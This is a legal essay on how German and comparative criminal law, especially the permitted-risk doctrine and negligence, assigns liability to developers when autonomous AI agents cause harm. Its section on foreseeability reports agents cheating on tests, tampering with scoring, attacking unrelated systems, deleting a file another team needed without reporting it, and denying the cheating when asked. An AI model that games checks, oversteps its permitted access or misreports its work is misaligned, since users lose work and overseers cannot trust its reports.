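# Permitted risk and developers' liability for harm done by autonomous AI agents

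## How law assigns fault when a machine causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. A business may set an agent to answer customers, write software or probe a computer network for weaknesses, and the agent chooses the steps. Sometimes a step does harm that nobody ordered, such as deleting records, entering a stranger's computer or, if the agent steers a physical machine, injuring someone. Lawyers then have to work out whether any person is at fault.

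Permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), an old doctrine in the criminal law of continental Europe, may help. It allows people to carry on some useful but dangerous activities, such as selling cars, and courts do not punish them for harm that occurs even though they took every required precaution. German lawyers developed the doctrine in the most detail. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) also describes Germany as a hard test case in its discussion of self-driving cars. German criminal law has resisted punishing anything but human beings, so a solution that fits there should fit almost anywhere.

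### Punishment and compensation

One accident can lead to a criminal trial, in which the state seeks to punish a person for a wrong, and a separate civil action, in which the injured party sues for compensation. Both may depend on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that the law requires. The required precautions make up the duty of care, and they are much the same in both kinds of court. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) argues that a criminal court should not demand more care than a civil one. But the criminal court must also consider what the particular defendant, with his or her own knowledge and abilities, could have foreseen and avoided.

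Criminal and civil law also differ in what must be proved and by whom. In England and the United States, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. The difference is smaller in Germany, where a civil judge must also be firmly convinced. Civil rules can, however, shift the burden of proof onto the defendant, and often do for manufacturers. In a criminal trial, every remaining doubt about the facts counts in favour of the accused, which is a serious obstacle for prosecutors when the facts include why an AI system did what it did.

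A company or its insurer usually pays civil damages, and under strict liability the company may owe them even if nobody was at fault. Only an individual can go to prison. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but the authorities can impose an administrative fine on it if its responsible staff have committed an offence on its behalf.

For most victims, compensation probably matters more than punishment. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, acknowledge this argument and warn lawyers not to expect too much of criminal law in controlling new technology. But they expect prosecutors to get involved after serious accidents anyway.

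### What a court must find before it convicts

Suppose a manager at a carmaker approves a model for sale although its brakes are unreliable in bad weather. A driver brakes in a storm, the car does not stop, and a pedestrian dies. Defective brakes are a stock example of a breached duty of care, and Gless and colleagues use it as well. A German court would take the case through roughly these steps:

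1. **Conduct and harm.** The manager approved the sale, and a person died.
2. **Causation.** Without the approval the car would not have been on the road and the pedestrian would have lived.
3. **Breach of the duty of care.** A careful person in the manager's position would have had the brakes tested in the wet, and would have held the car back.
4. **Foreseeability and objective imputation.** Such a person could have expected harm of this kind, and the death came from the very danger that made the approval wrong. If the pedestrian stepped out so late that perfect brakes would not have helped, the case fails here.
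5. **Unlawfulness.** No justification, such as an emergency, excuses the conduct.
6. **Personal guilt.** This manager was personally able to see the danger and act on it. Someone who signed the approval in a state of confusion after a sudden illness might escape at this point.

Scholars disagree about the order of the elements of negligence, particularly whether foreseeability belongs with the breach or with imputation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, covers nearly all of these elements in a one-sentence definition, which Rettenmaier quoted in a written statement to the German parliament in 2026. Under it, a person acts negligently by breaching a duty that he or she was personally able to keep, if the breach causes a result that was foreseeable both in general and to that person.

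Few defendants avoid a finding of fault at the sixth step because, as Kızılırmak observes, courts usually infer from the general standard that the individual could have met it. Pleading incompetence does not help either, because a person who takes on a task beyond their abilities is at fault for taking it on. This rule would apply to a hobbyist who releases an agent without understanding it. There are two views on how to decide whether the hobbyist owes the same care as a large technology company. On the prevailing view, courts start from a general standard, with special standards for experts. A rival view measures care by the individual's own abilities from the outset, and so expects exceptionally gifted people to use their gifts. Kızılırmak thinks the two views rarely produce different verdicts.

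To prove criminal negligence, American prosecutors must show a gross deviation from reasonable care, whereas in Germany ordinary carelessness is enough to convict someone of negligent homicide.

### No punishment without guilt

The sixth step rests on the guilt principle, which bars courts from punishing anyone who is not personally to blame. The reasoning goes back to a 1952 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, which Gless and colleagues summarise. The court held that adults are capable of choosing right over wrong, so others may blame them when they choose wrong. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that even a constitutional amendment could not abolish the principle, because it is rooted in human dignity.

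Several rules in Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) follow from this. Children under 14 act without guilt, as do people whose mental disorder keeps them from understanding that an act is wrong. When several people take part in an offence, each answers only for their own guilt. An employer may well owe damages for an employee's mistake but cannot go to prison for it. Likewise, a court cannot convict an engineer merely because a machine caused terrible harm and somebody ought to answer for it.

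So why not put the machine on trial? Gless and colleagues take this up in three steps.

Whether a machine can act depends on how an act is defined. On a thin definition, an act is any movement that another agent has not fully determined, so a self-driving car may act when it decides not to stop at a junction. On a thick definition, an act requires a will that sets its own goals. The robots of 2016 did not meet the thick definition because they worked out their own steps toward goals that people had given them. The three scholars do not choose between the definitions.

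Someone can be blamed only if they could have recognised that an act was wrong and refrained from it. Some German theorists prefer to explain guilt by its social function, arguing that punishment restores public confidence in a rule that the offender has called into question. But this account also requires an offender who can argue about rules and respond to reproach. The paper concludes that a robot cannot be blamed on either account, because it has no conscience and cannot reflect on its past.

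A robot owns nothing, so its owner would pay any fine meant to punish the robot. Dismantling the robot would mean nothing to it, though it may look like an execution to an onlooker, because the robot has no will to go on existing and does not understand why anyone is dismantling it.

The second step is now the most dated. Language models discuss right and wrong fluently, and the paper that made this argument predicted that machines able to handle moral questions would reopen the matter. But fluent discussion may not amount to a capacity for guilt, and in 2024 Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* still called the idea of a criminally liable AI premature, since the systems lacked self-awareness and purposes of their own. The third step holds up better. American courts do punish companies, which have no conscience either, but a fine on a company reaches shareholders and managers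 who can change how it behaves. A fine on an agent would fall on its owner, so it seems simpler to ask directly whether the owner did anything wrong.

### The people behind an agent, and the responsibility gap

More than one party could be at fault. Suppose a travel company offers its customers an agent that books trips. A *model developer* trained the underlying AI model. An *agent builder* connected that model to a web browser, a payment system and a set of instructions. The travel company is the *deployer*, the business or person that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The customer who types in a request is the *user*. One firm can fill several of these roles, and "developer" on its own covers both the firm that trains the model and the firm that builds and releases the agent. Within each firm, different people design, test and monitor. German criminal law deals only with individuals,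 so a prosecutor has to identify which of these people is responsible.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who can justly be blamed. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, he reasoned, because that person can know what the machine will do and can control it. But the maker of a machine that learns from experience cannot predict its behavior, even in principle. The maker therefore lacks the control that responsibility requires, and blaming the maker would be unjust. Since society is not going to give such machines up, it faces what Matthias called a *responsibility gap*, in which serious harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for blame.

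The argument is weak where it infers that a developer who cannot predict an agent's particular act has no control over the agent. Such a developer may still be able to test the agent, restrict its access, monitor it and switch it off. Gless and colleagues argue that people who release a robot have duties of care precisely because it is unpredictable. Kızılırmak likewise holds that human control shrinks as machines become autonomous but does not vanish, and that much of it moves into design, training and updates. A developer who neglects those tasks is negligent in the ordinary way, so there is no responsibility gap.

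This reply leaves two cases unresolved. In the first, everyone took the required care and the agent still caused harm, which is the case that permitted risk addresses. In the second, somebody was careless but nobody can show who, a difficulty Sachoulidou discusses as the "problem of many hands". Industrial teams develop, train and monitor these systems, and it can be very hard to isolate the critical mistake or trace its path through a system that even engineers struggle to interpret. Because every doubt counts in favour of the accused, they may all go free.

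Gless and colleagues argue against any blanket exemption from liability because they fear that public support for robots could collapse if neither the machines nor the people behind them were ever held responsible. Sachoulidou is more willing to accept a gap in responsibility where the causal link to a person's conduct is missing. She sees the alternative as using whoever happens to be closest to the machine as a means of reducing impunity. It is hard to disagree with her if one takes the guilt principle seriously, and the victim's claim to compensation does not depend on a conviction.

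### Which careless harms are crimes at all

Another gap has nothing to do with machines' ability to learn. Under section 15 of Germany's *Criminal Code*, only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute expressly extends the offence to negligence. Article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* contains the same rule. A developer who carelessly causes a foreseeable harm is therefore criminally liable only if a statute makes it an offence to cause that harm negligently.

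The table gives the legal position on harms that an AI agent might plausibly cause. It follows the official English translation of the German code, which is current to November 2021.

| Harm | Is carelessness a crime? | Longest prison term for it |
|---|---|---|
| Death (section 222) | Yes | 5 years |
| Bodily injury (229) | Yes | 3 years |
| Setting fire to buildings and certain other property (306d) | Yes | 5 years |
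| Dangerous interference with rail, ship, air or road traffic (315, 315b) | Yes | 2 years if careless throughout |
| Disrupting a public telecommunications system (317) | Yes | 1 year |
| Polluting water (324) | Yes | 3 years |
| Gaining access to protected data (202a) | No | – |
| Fraud and computer fraud (263, 263a) | No | – |
| Damaging property (303) | No | – |
| Deleting or altering data (303a) | No | – |
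| Computer sabotage (303b) | No | – |
| Disrupting the public power supply (316b) | No | – |

The upper half consists largely of dangers to life, physical safety and the environment. It omits most computer offences and most ways of losing other people's money. The financial exceptions are narrow, such as reckless subsidy fraud, bankruptcy and bookkeeping offences.

Suppose a careless developer releases an agent that wipes a hospital's records. Even if restoring them from a backup is very expensive, the developer has committed no offence against the data, because section 303a requires intent. But if a patient dies because the records were gone, the same carelessness may amount to negligent homicide.

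Legislators draw this line and can move it. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), a bill of May 2026, would bring the environmental offences into line with an EU directive, and a parliamentary committee held a hearing on it in early July (Petzsche and Bohn, *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht*, 2026). The bill keeps simple negligence punishable for releases of ionising radiation and raises the maximum prison term from two years to three, although Rettenmaier reads the directive as requiring punishment only for recklessness, a more serious form of carelessness.

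The computer offences, by contrast, expose a security researcher who breaks in on purpose to prosecution, but not a developer whose carelessness leads an agent to break in. In August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computing society, was still complaining that sections 202a to 202c stand in the way of outside researchers who want to report flaws responsibly.

Liability then depends on the line between carelessness and intent, and intent covers more than a layperson might expect. Under the Swiss code, a person acts wilfully if they regard the result as possible and accept it. German lawyers recognise a similar form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, and contrast it with conscious negligence, where a person sees the danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen. If a developer knows that its agents sometimes enter systems they were told to leave alone, and releases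 them anyway, the distinction depends on whether the people in charge accepted the next break-in or trusted that it would not happen. The German criminal lawyer Susanne Beck, whom Sachoulidou cites, doubts that a merely general awareness that an AI system might do damage is enough for intent.

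## What a developer must be able to foresee

Prosecutors who allege carelessness or intent must prove what the people in charge of an agent expected, or could have expected, when they released it. This is manageable with most products. If brakes fail in the rain, for example, an engineer can usually say which test would have shown the fault. But the developer of an AI agent cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

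### The tiger and the opposite mistake

Gless and colleagues accept neither of two conclusions that a lawyer might draw from a machine's unpredictability. One is that the developer is innocent, because the machine acted on its own and nobody could have known what it would do. The other is that the developer is always responsible, because everybody knows that an unpredictable machine may do harm, which makes any harm foreseeable.

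One argument against excusing the developer compares the developer to a zoo manager who releases a tiger from its cage. The tiger kills people in the street. The manager cannot plead that nobody can control a wild animal, because that is exactly why he had to keep the cage shut. His inability to foresee whom the tiger would attack does not excuse him. By contrast, someone who touches a wire with no reason to suspect that it leads to a bomb is not negligent, since even a careful person would have seen no danger.

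Negligence does not require a developer to predict the agent's particular action, but some writers still treat unpredictability as an excuse. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, follows Matthias in doing so and proposes new strict liability offences to fill the resulting gap.

The tiger analogy may extend liability too far. If it is enough that a developer could foresee *some* harm, every developer of an agent meets that test from the day of release. If developers also have a duty not to expose others to dangers they cannot control, releasing the agent already breaches that duty, and a court would only have to decide whether the agent caused the harm. Gless and colleagues call this de facto strict liability, and in criminal law it conflicts with the guilt principle. Such a rule is harmless for tigers, since zoos have no good reason to release them, but it would amount to a ban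 on releasing agents.

### The horse that caught the reins

German judges refused to equate foreseeable harm with negligence as early as 1897, when the Reichsgericht, then the country's highest criminal court, decided the *Leinenfänger* ("rein-catcher") case. A cab driver had to work with a horse that often trapped the reins under its tail, which made it hard to control. Both he and the cab's owner knew this. The driver asked for another horse, but the owner refused, and the driver feared he would lose his job if he didn't go out. One day the horse caught a rein, bolted and ran into a pedestrian, who broke a leg.

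The court upheld the driver's acquittal even though he had foreseen just this sort of accident. It reasoned that foreseeing a possible injury does not alone make a person negligent. A judge must also ask whether the person, by carrying on, failed to show the consideration he owed others, and whether it was fair to expect this driver to give up his livelihood instead.

The case is good authority for the general proposition, but a technology company should not rely on it too heavily. German lawyers now mostly cite it on the narrower question of whether it was reasonable to demand lawful conduct from someone under pressure. A company that releases a dangerous agent is more like the owner, who could have supplied a different horse. An engineer whose superiors overrode a warning is more like the driver, although a modern court might well expect an engineer with other job prospects to refuse.

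So foreseeability is necessary for negligence and does not suffice for it. It still matters a good deal how much foresight is necessary.

### The kind of harm or the exact course of events

Suppose an agent is told to free disk space and deletes files that another team is using. A developer can always foresee that an agent might do some harm, but never that it would delete these particular files on this particular afternoon because it misread a folder name. Almost any case can therefore come out either way if lawyers are free to choose how they describe the event.

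German courts require that the defendant could have foreseen the harmful result and, in broad outline, how it might come about. The defendant need not have been able to foresee the intermediate steps, but the harm doesn't count as foreseeable if the chain of events was so far outside ordinary experience that nobody could have expected it. A carmaker, for example, can foresee that a self-driving car may misread its surroundings and hit something. It need not foresee the specific circumstances, such as the white lorry against a bright sky in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began abusing people soon after its release in 2016, so anyone who later instructed a chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims could foresee that it might insult people, even without knowing whom or how.

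Common-law courts reach a similar position. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares legal systems and finds that a civil defendant is liable only if they could have foreseen at least the type of harm, even under strict liability. The paper finds the same limit in international sales law, where a party who breaks a contract owes only for losses that it foresaw or should have foreseen. Because some machine-learning systems can cause harms that are not foreseeable in this sense, the paper proposes a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, to compensate victims whose lawsuits would fail.

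The worry seems justified for new types of harm, but these are probably rare. When an agent deletes data or breaks into a stranger's computer, the type of harm is familiar even if the agent's method is new.

American criminal law emphasizes the size of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person is negligent if they should have been aware of a *substantial and unjustifiable* risk. A developer who knows only that agents sometimes misbehave can foresee harm in the German sense, but an American jury may decide that the risk was too small to count as substantial.

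### Whose knowledge counts

A court judges foreseeability by asking what a careful person in the defendant's line of work would have expected. This person need not be the best-informed expert, but if the defendant knew more than such a person would, the court takes that into account as well. The German criminal lawyers Claus Roxin and Luís Greco summarise this by saying that the standard should be general downwards and individual upwards. For example, a doctor who knows of a patient's rare allergy may not rely on a standard procedure that doesn't allow for it, and a lorry driver who notices that the cyclist ahead is drunk must leave more room than usual when overtaking.

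For AI developers, what they actually know matters more than what an average expert could foresee. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so there is hardly an average expert to compare them with, and some dangers may be known only to a handful of people on one team. If a developer's own testers find that an agent can escape from a restricted environment, a court will take that finding into account when it judges the release, even if no careful outsider could have made it.

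In Germany, however, a prosecutor has to prove what an individual knew or should have known. A tester's knowledge is not automatically attributed to the manager who approved the release, so proof will depend largely on emails and minutes. A manager who never opened the test report lacks the knowledge needed for intent, but may still be negligent because a careful manager would have read it.

### Judging from the day of release

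In 2015 a South Korean woman was napping on her floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair. Gless and colleagues use the accident to introduce liability for negligence. The question is whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it. Today it seems obvious that a machine that vacuums the floor may also suck up hair, particularly in a country where many people sleep on the floor, but this may have been much less obvious to the people who designed the sensors.

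Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely various outcomes had been. People he had told of an outcome rated it as more likely than people he had told nothing did. Asking the people he had told to answer as if they did not know the outcome made little difference.

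Judges always know the outcome, which can make a harm seem more foreseeable than it was. To guard against this hindsight bias, they have to reconstruct what a careful developer could have known on the day of release and leave out whatever investigators learned from the accident. Otherwise they will find nearly every harm foreseeable, and negligence will turn into strict liability without any legislature having decided on it.

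The same rule works against developers as accidents accumulate. A manufacturer may escape blame for the first accident of a new kind, but its competitors can hardly call the second one unforeseeable. Records of misconduct by agents are therefore important evidence of what developers could foresee. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue maintained by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. METR began the collection for a risk report covering February and March 2026, so specialists evidently knew of such conduct before the break-ins of that summer.

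### What published test results prove

Tests can show more than a list of accidents can, because they measure how often a particular model misbehaves under known conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on computer security tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included attacks on unrelated systems. The researchers found no link between cheating and capability, and suspected that the cause was the way developers train their models. If they are right, a developer could foresee the conduct and do something about it.

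On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, and finished without reporting it.

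The harm was foreseeable for both developers, even though one agent cheated at a rate of 62.8% and the other at 0.8%. Both developers can foresee that their agents will sometimes cheat. If customers gave GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent with the lower rate, a million tasks like those in the test, and it cheated at the same rate, it would cheat about 8,000 times. The difference between the rates matters in deciding whether the developers took enough care, and whether either could honestly trust that nothing would go wrong.

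A defence lawyer could reasonably reply that a score published in December doesn't show what a developer could have known in June. Testers also choose scenarios that encourage cheating, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. And cheating on a small task is a different harm from breaking into a hospital's network.

The last of these is the strongest, though there is some evidence against it. Cawley's (2026) article on the Gray Swan results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August (mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026) found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That makes the inference from small cheats to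 serious harm reasonable, but a criminal court would probably still want evidence about the particular model.

Low scores can also favour the developer by making harm seem less foreseeable than it was. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Among agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who sells agents for work in teams can no longer rely on single-agent tests to show that harm was unforeseeable.

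Prosecutors may find their best evidence of what a developer could foresee in the developer's own documents. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests and the risks they revealed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on "blocker deception" and another on the company's internal use of the models. Such a card is evidence that the company took care to look for dangers, but it also proves which dangers the company had found by the date of publication.

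### Knowing the danger and accepting it

Proof of knowledge can turn a case of negligence into one of *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, if the defendant also accepted the harm.

A person can accept a result without wanting it. In a 1955 case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance and at first decided against choking him with a leather strap because they feared it might kill him. When their other method failed, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions, although they had not wanted him to die.

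Judges cannot observe a defendant's state of mind, so they infer acceptance largely from how dangerous the conduct was. In 2020 the same court upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced through central Berlin at 160 km/h or more, driven through a red light and killed another motorist, although he had not set out to kill anybody. But dangerous conduct alone does not prove acceptance, and judges must also consider everything that suggests the defendant trusted in a good outcome.

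For agents, this means that a developer's response to a bad test result matters more than the result itself. Suppose two developers learn that their agents often enter systems they were told to leave alone. One restricts the agent's network access, tests it again, sees a large improvement and releases it. The other releases its agent unchanged because a competitor is about to launch. If both agents then break into a company's computers, the first developer had reasons, though insufficient ones, to trust that this would not happen, while the second seems to have had none. Gless and colleagues likewise accept that a producer who knows of a danger and fails to act may be guilty of intentional injury or even homicide.

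The distinction between accepting a harm and hoping to avoid it matters most for harm to computer systems and data, because causing such harm through carelessness is not a crime in Germany. In American law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For offences that require only recklessness, a prosecutor therefore need not prove whether the defendant accepted the harm or hoped to avoid it. However, the main federal statute on computer intrusion requires intentional access.

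### The developer who does not test

If test results can prove that a developer knew of a risk, the developer may be better off not testing. The German criminal lawyer Friedrich-Christian Schroeder raised a general form of this objection in 1979, arguing that holding capable people to a higher standard might discourage people from becoming capable. An AI company could likewise conclude that a more capable safety team would subject it to a higher standard.

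The usual reply is that failing to test is itself a breach of the duty of care. According to Gless and colleagues, producers must make sure before a launch that the product meets current scientific and technical standards and has been adequately tested, and must closely monitor how a learning machine develops. The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf also expects manufacturers to research how their systems might fail. A developer who saw no danger because he never looked for it is therefore negligent if he had reason to look, as every professional developer of agents did by the second half of 2026.

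This reply is good where negligence is a crime, as it is for death and bodily injury. Even there, the prosecutor must usually show that proper testing would have revealed the danger, which is difficult for rare failures. If an agent misbehaves in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, there is a 45% chance that 100 test runs will show no misbehavior. If it misbehaves in 62.8% of runs, five runs would almost certainly reveal it.

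The reply fails where the law punishes only intentional harm. A developer who has tested an agent knows what it does, while one who hasn't knows only that agents in general sometimes misbehave. Beck's doubt about whether such general awareness is enough for intent would help the untested agent's developer in court. American courts can partly remedy this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. German courts can treat indifference to a harm as acceptance of it, but only if the defendant recognised the danger. For break-ins and lost data, then, a German developer who avoids testing may be safer from prosecution than one who tests and releases anyway. Legislators could remove that advantage by making the tests compulsory and punishing developers who skip them, whether or not any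 harm follows.

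## What the permitted risk doctrine says

The permitted risk doctrine protects people who carry on a useful activity from criminal liability for harm it causes, provided that they take every required precaution. It covers harm that comes from the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after those precautions. For example, every driver can foresee that driving might injure somebody, but a careful driver who has an accident is not a criminal. The doctrine applies whatever a person's circumstances, whereas the judges in the *Leinenfänger* case excused a cab driver because he feared for his job.

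### From railways to road traffic

According to Friedrich-Christian Schroeder, an appeal court in Munich ruled in 1861 that running a railway was unlawful because trains were dangerous. Kızılırmak repeats the story but could not confirm it. By the end of the century, lawyers accepted that people had to tolerate some danger to use new technology.

Mines and factories had meanwhile drawn large numbers of people into dangerous work. In the last quarter of the nineteenth century, the Reichsgericht decided many cases of workers killed or injured in industrial plants, mostly because the plants lacked protective equipment and technical safeguards. Ordinary negligence law could deal with those cases, and lawyers needed a new idea only when people were injured even though the plant had all the safeguards.

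Carl Ludwig von Bar described that situation in 1871, though he did not use the term "permitted risk". He wrote that some dangerous businesses meet essential needs, yet statistics show that over a long enough period they will injure a certain number of people, some fatally. In 1895 Alexander Löffler proposed that the law should allow a risky act if the public interest in it outweighs the danger. Karl Binding developed the idea into a legal concept in 1919 but justified it differently. He argued that nobody should blame people for carrying on a beneficial activity if the only way to avoid its risk is to give it up.

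Löffler's test and Binding's can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a sawmill is well worth its dangers, but a cheap guard on the blade would prevent most of the injuries. Löffler's test, taken alone, would excuse an owner who doesn't install the guard, but Binding's would not, because the owner can avoid the danger and keep the mill. German lawyers now require both that the activity be worth its risks and that the risks be unavoidable.

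### Social adequacy and Welzel's warning

In 1939 Hans Welzel made permitted risk part of a broader theory called *social adequacy* (*soziale Adäquanz*). He argued that conduct within the customary order of community life is not criminal, even if it matches the wording of an offence. A common example is the postman's New Year's gift. Section 331 of the *Criminal Code* forbids officials to accept benefits for doing their job, but nobody thinks a postman is corrupt for accepting a small present. In Welzel's theory, permitted risk covered the socially adequate acts that put other people in particular danger. He thought that a law that tried to prevent every danger would turn the world into a museum, and that society tolerated these acts because they were useful and the danger was necessary.

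Welzel also warned in a footnote that sophisticated criminals might use permitted risk as cover, by choosing an outwardly lawful activity in order to cause harm. Kızılırmak takes up the warning and concludes that anyone who acts with intent should face prosecution for an intentional crime.

That is harder to apply than it sounds. German law students learn the case of a nephew who urges his rich uncle to fly often, hoping he will die in a crash. If the uncle does die, most German lawyers would acquit the nephew, because his hopes do not make the flight more dangerous. But if the nephew knows that somebody has hidden a bomb on the plane, he is guilty of homicide, because he is exposing his uncle to more than the ordinary risk of flying. It is therefore easier to identify Welzel's criminal by what he knew than by what he wished for.

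Social adequacy remains controversial. Welzel first held that socially adequate conduct falls outside the definition of an offence, but later treated social adequacy as a justification. Critics complain that there are no objective criteria for deciding which customs count. They ask, for example, whether male circumcision is socially adequate, and point out that if each group could judge its own customs, the theory might excuse female circumcision or even honour killings. Roxin and Greco would instead read each offence narrowly, in light of the interest it protects.

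Kızılırmak follows Manfred Maiwald, who keeps both permitted risk and social adequacy but gives them different purposes. Calling a risk permitted states a conclusion, and social adequacy gives the reason, which is that society has come to accept the risk. This makes the concepts easier to tell apart, but it also lets public feeling influence the law, and public feeling is a poor guide to danger. Many people, for example, fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous.

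### The rule, step by step

Suppose a chemical works produces disinfectant for hospitals. One night gas escapes and kills a neighbour, and a prosecutor charges the manager with negligent homicide. The manager can rely on permitted risk if four things are true:

1. The activity is useful to society, as the production of disinfectant clearly is.
2. Nobody can remove the danger without giving up the activity. If a harmless process would produce the same disinfectant at a similar cost, the manager should have used it.
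3. The manager took every required precaution, including maintenance, alarms and training.
4. The death came from the danger that remained after those precautions.

Eric Hilgendorf holds that the permission covers both the activity and any harm that occurs within the permission's limits. If it covered only the running of the works, it would give very little protection to the manager, who could run them lawfully for years and still go to prison after the first unavoidable fatal accident.

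In 1975 Bernd Schünemann proposed a scale with four levels, on which more useful activities may carry more risk. He classed walking a predator through the streets as a luxury, which is negligent if it poses even a slight danger to others. Walking a dog is a common activity, so a low level of danger is acceptable and passers-by can be expected to take ordinary care. Motor traffic brings large benefits, so society accepts a moderate danger that people cannot remove by being careful themselves. He called railways essential and held that society should accept still larger residual risks from them if further safety measures are impossible or would make the trains impractical.

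The scale measures how much danger society should tolerate, which may be far more than an activity causes. For example, Schünemann would allow trains to be more dangerous than cars, although trains are now much safer. People can also disagree about where an activity belongs on the scale, especially when one group finds it essential and another has no use for it.

The law does not require every possible precaution. It lets drivers go faster than walking pace, even though cars would kill hardly anybody if they never did. Wolfgang Mitsch argues that excessive caution can do more harm than good, because in 99 out of 100 cases nothing would have happened anyway. Kızılırmak answers that perhaps nothing happens in those 99 cases because people are careful. Both may be right about different precautions, so a court has to ask what a particular precaution would have prevented and what burden it would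 have imposed. The importance of the activity also matters, so an ambulance driver on an emergency call may take risks that other drivers have to avoid.

Few countries have put the rule into a statute. Slovakia did so in section 27 of its 2005 Penal Code, which Kızılırmak quotes. The section exempts people who carry out a socially beneficial activity in production or research, in line with current knowledge, if they cannot achieve the expected benefit without endangering a protected interest. The exemption does not apply if the result is evidently disproportionate to the risk, or if the activity clearly conflicts with binding regulations, the public interest, the principles of humanity or good morals. It is narrower than the German doctrine, which also covers activities outside production and research, such as driving to work. German judges have no such statute and must rely on case law and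 scholarship.

### The Kalkar decision

The best-known German ruling on residual risk comes from constitutional law. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to license a reactor only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeal court doubted that such a general clause was enough for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament had to set more specific criteria.

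In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, and that parliament had done so by passing the Act. Parliament could leave the technical details to the authorities, who were better placed to adjust safety measures as knowledge advanced. The court reasoned that rigid rules would soon become outdated and make reactors less safe.

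The judges compared three standards of safety that a statute can adopt. If the statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, the authorities need only find out what most practitioners do, but practice lags behind the latest developments. A reference to the state of the art avoids that delay but makes the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to existing scientific knowledge.

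Even this standard leaves a residual risk. The court explained that the Act did not accept any actual damage from a reactor, but allowed the authorities to grant a licence even though nobody could exclude future damage with certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. Kızılırmak summarises the threshold by saying that a residual risk is acceptable if a harmful event is practically impossible by current scientific and technological standards. All citizens must share the remaining uncertainty as a socially adequate burden.

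The court imposed this burden on citizens because human knowledge is limited. Kersten (2012) explains in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* that engineers estimate the probability of an accident from experience, and that the judges regarded such knowledge as approximate and open to correction by the next event. A state that had to rule out every danger would therefore have to refuse every licence. It would also restrict the freedoms of research, occupation and property that protect people who develop new technology.

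In 2010 the court applied the same standard to experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It repeated that science and technology must practically rule out a disaster of apocalyptic proportions, but that people have to tolerate inescapable risks.

Defence lawyers should be careful with *Kalkar*. The court decided what the state may license and did not have to decide whom to punish after an accident. It was also considering a disaster thought to be practically impossible, whereas more than 2,000 people die on German roads every year, and everybody knows that about as many will die next year. Lawyers use the term "residual risk" for both, but *Kalkar* supports the permission to drive only in a general way, because road deaths are expected.

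### Where the doctrine belongs in a criminal case

German scholars agree that a person who stays within the permitted risk should go unpunished, but on little else about the doctrine. They dispute which element of a crime is missing. The manager of the chemical works goes free on every view, but the choice between them can affect what the victim is allowed to do. Suppose another neighbour sees the gas drifting toward her house, breaks into the works and smashes a control cabinet to stop the leak. She has deliberately damaged someone else's property, so she needs a defence of her own.

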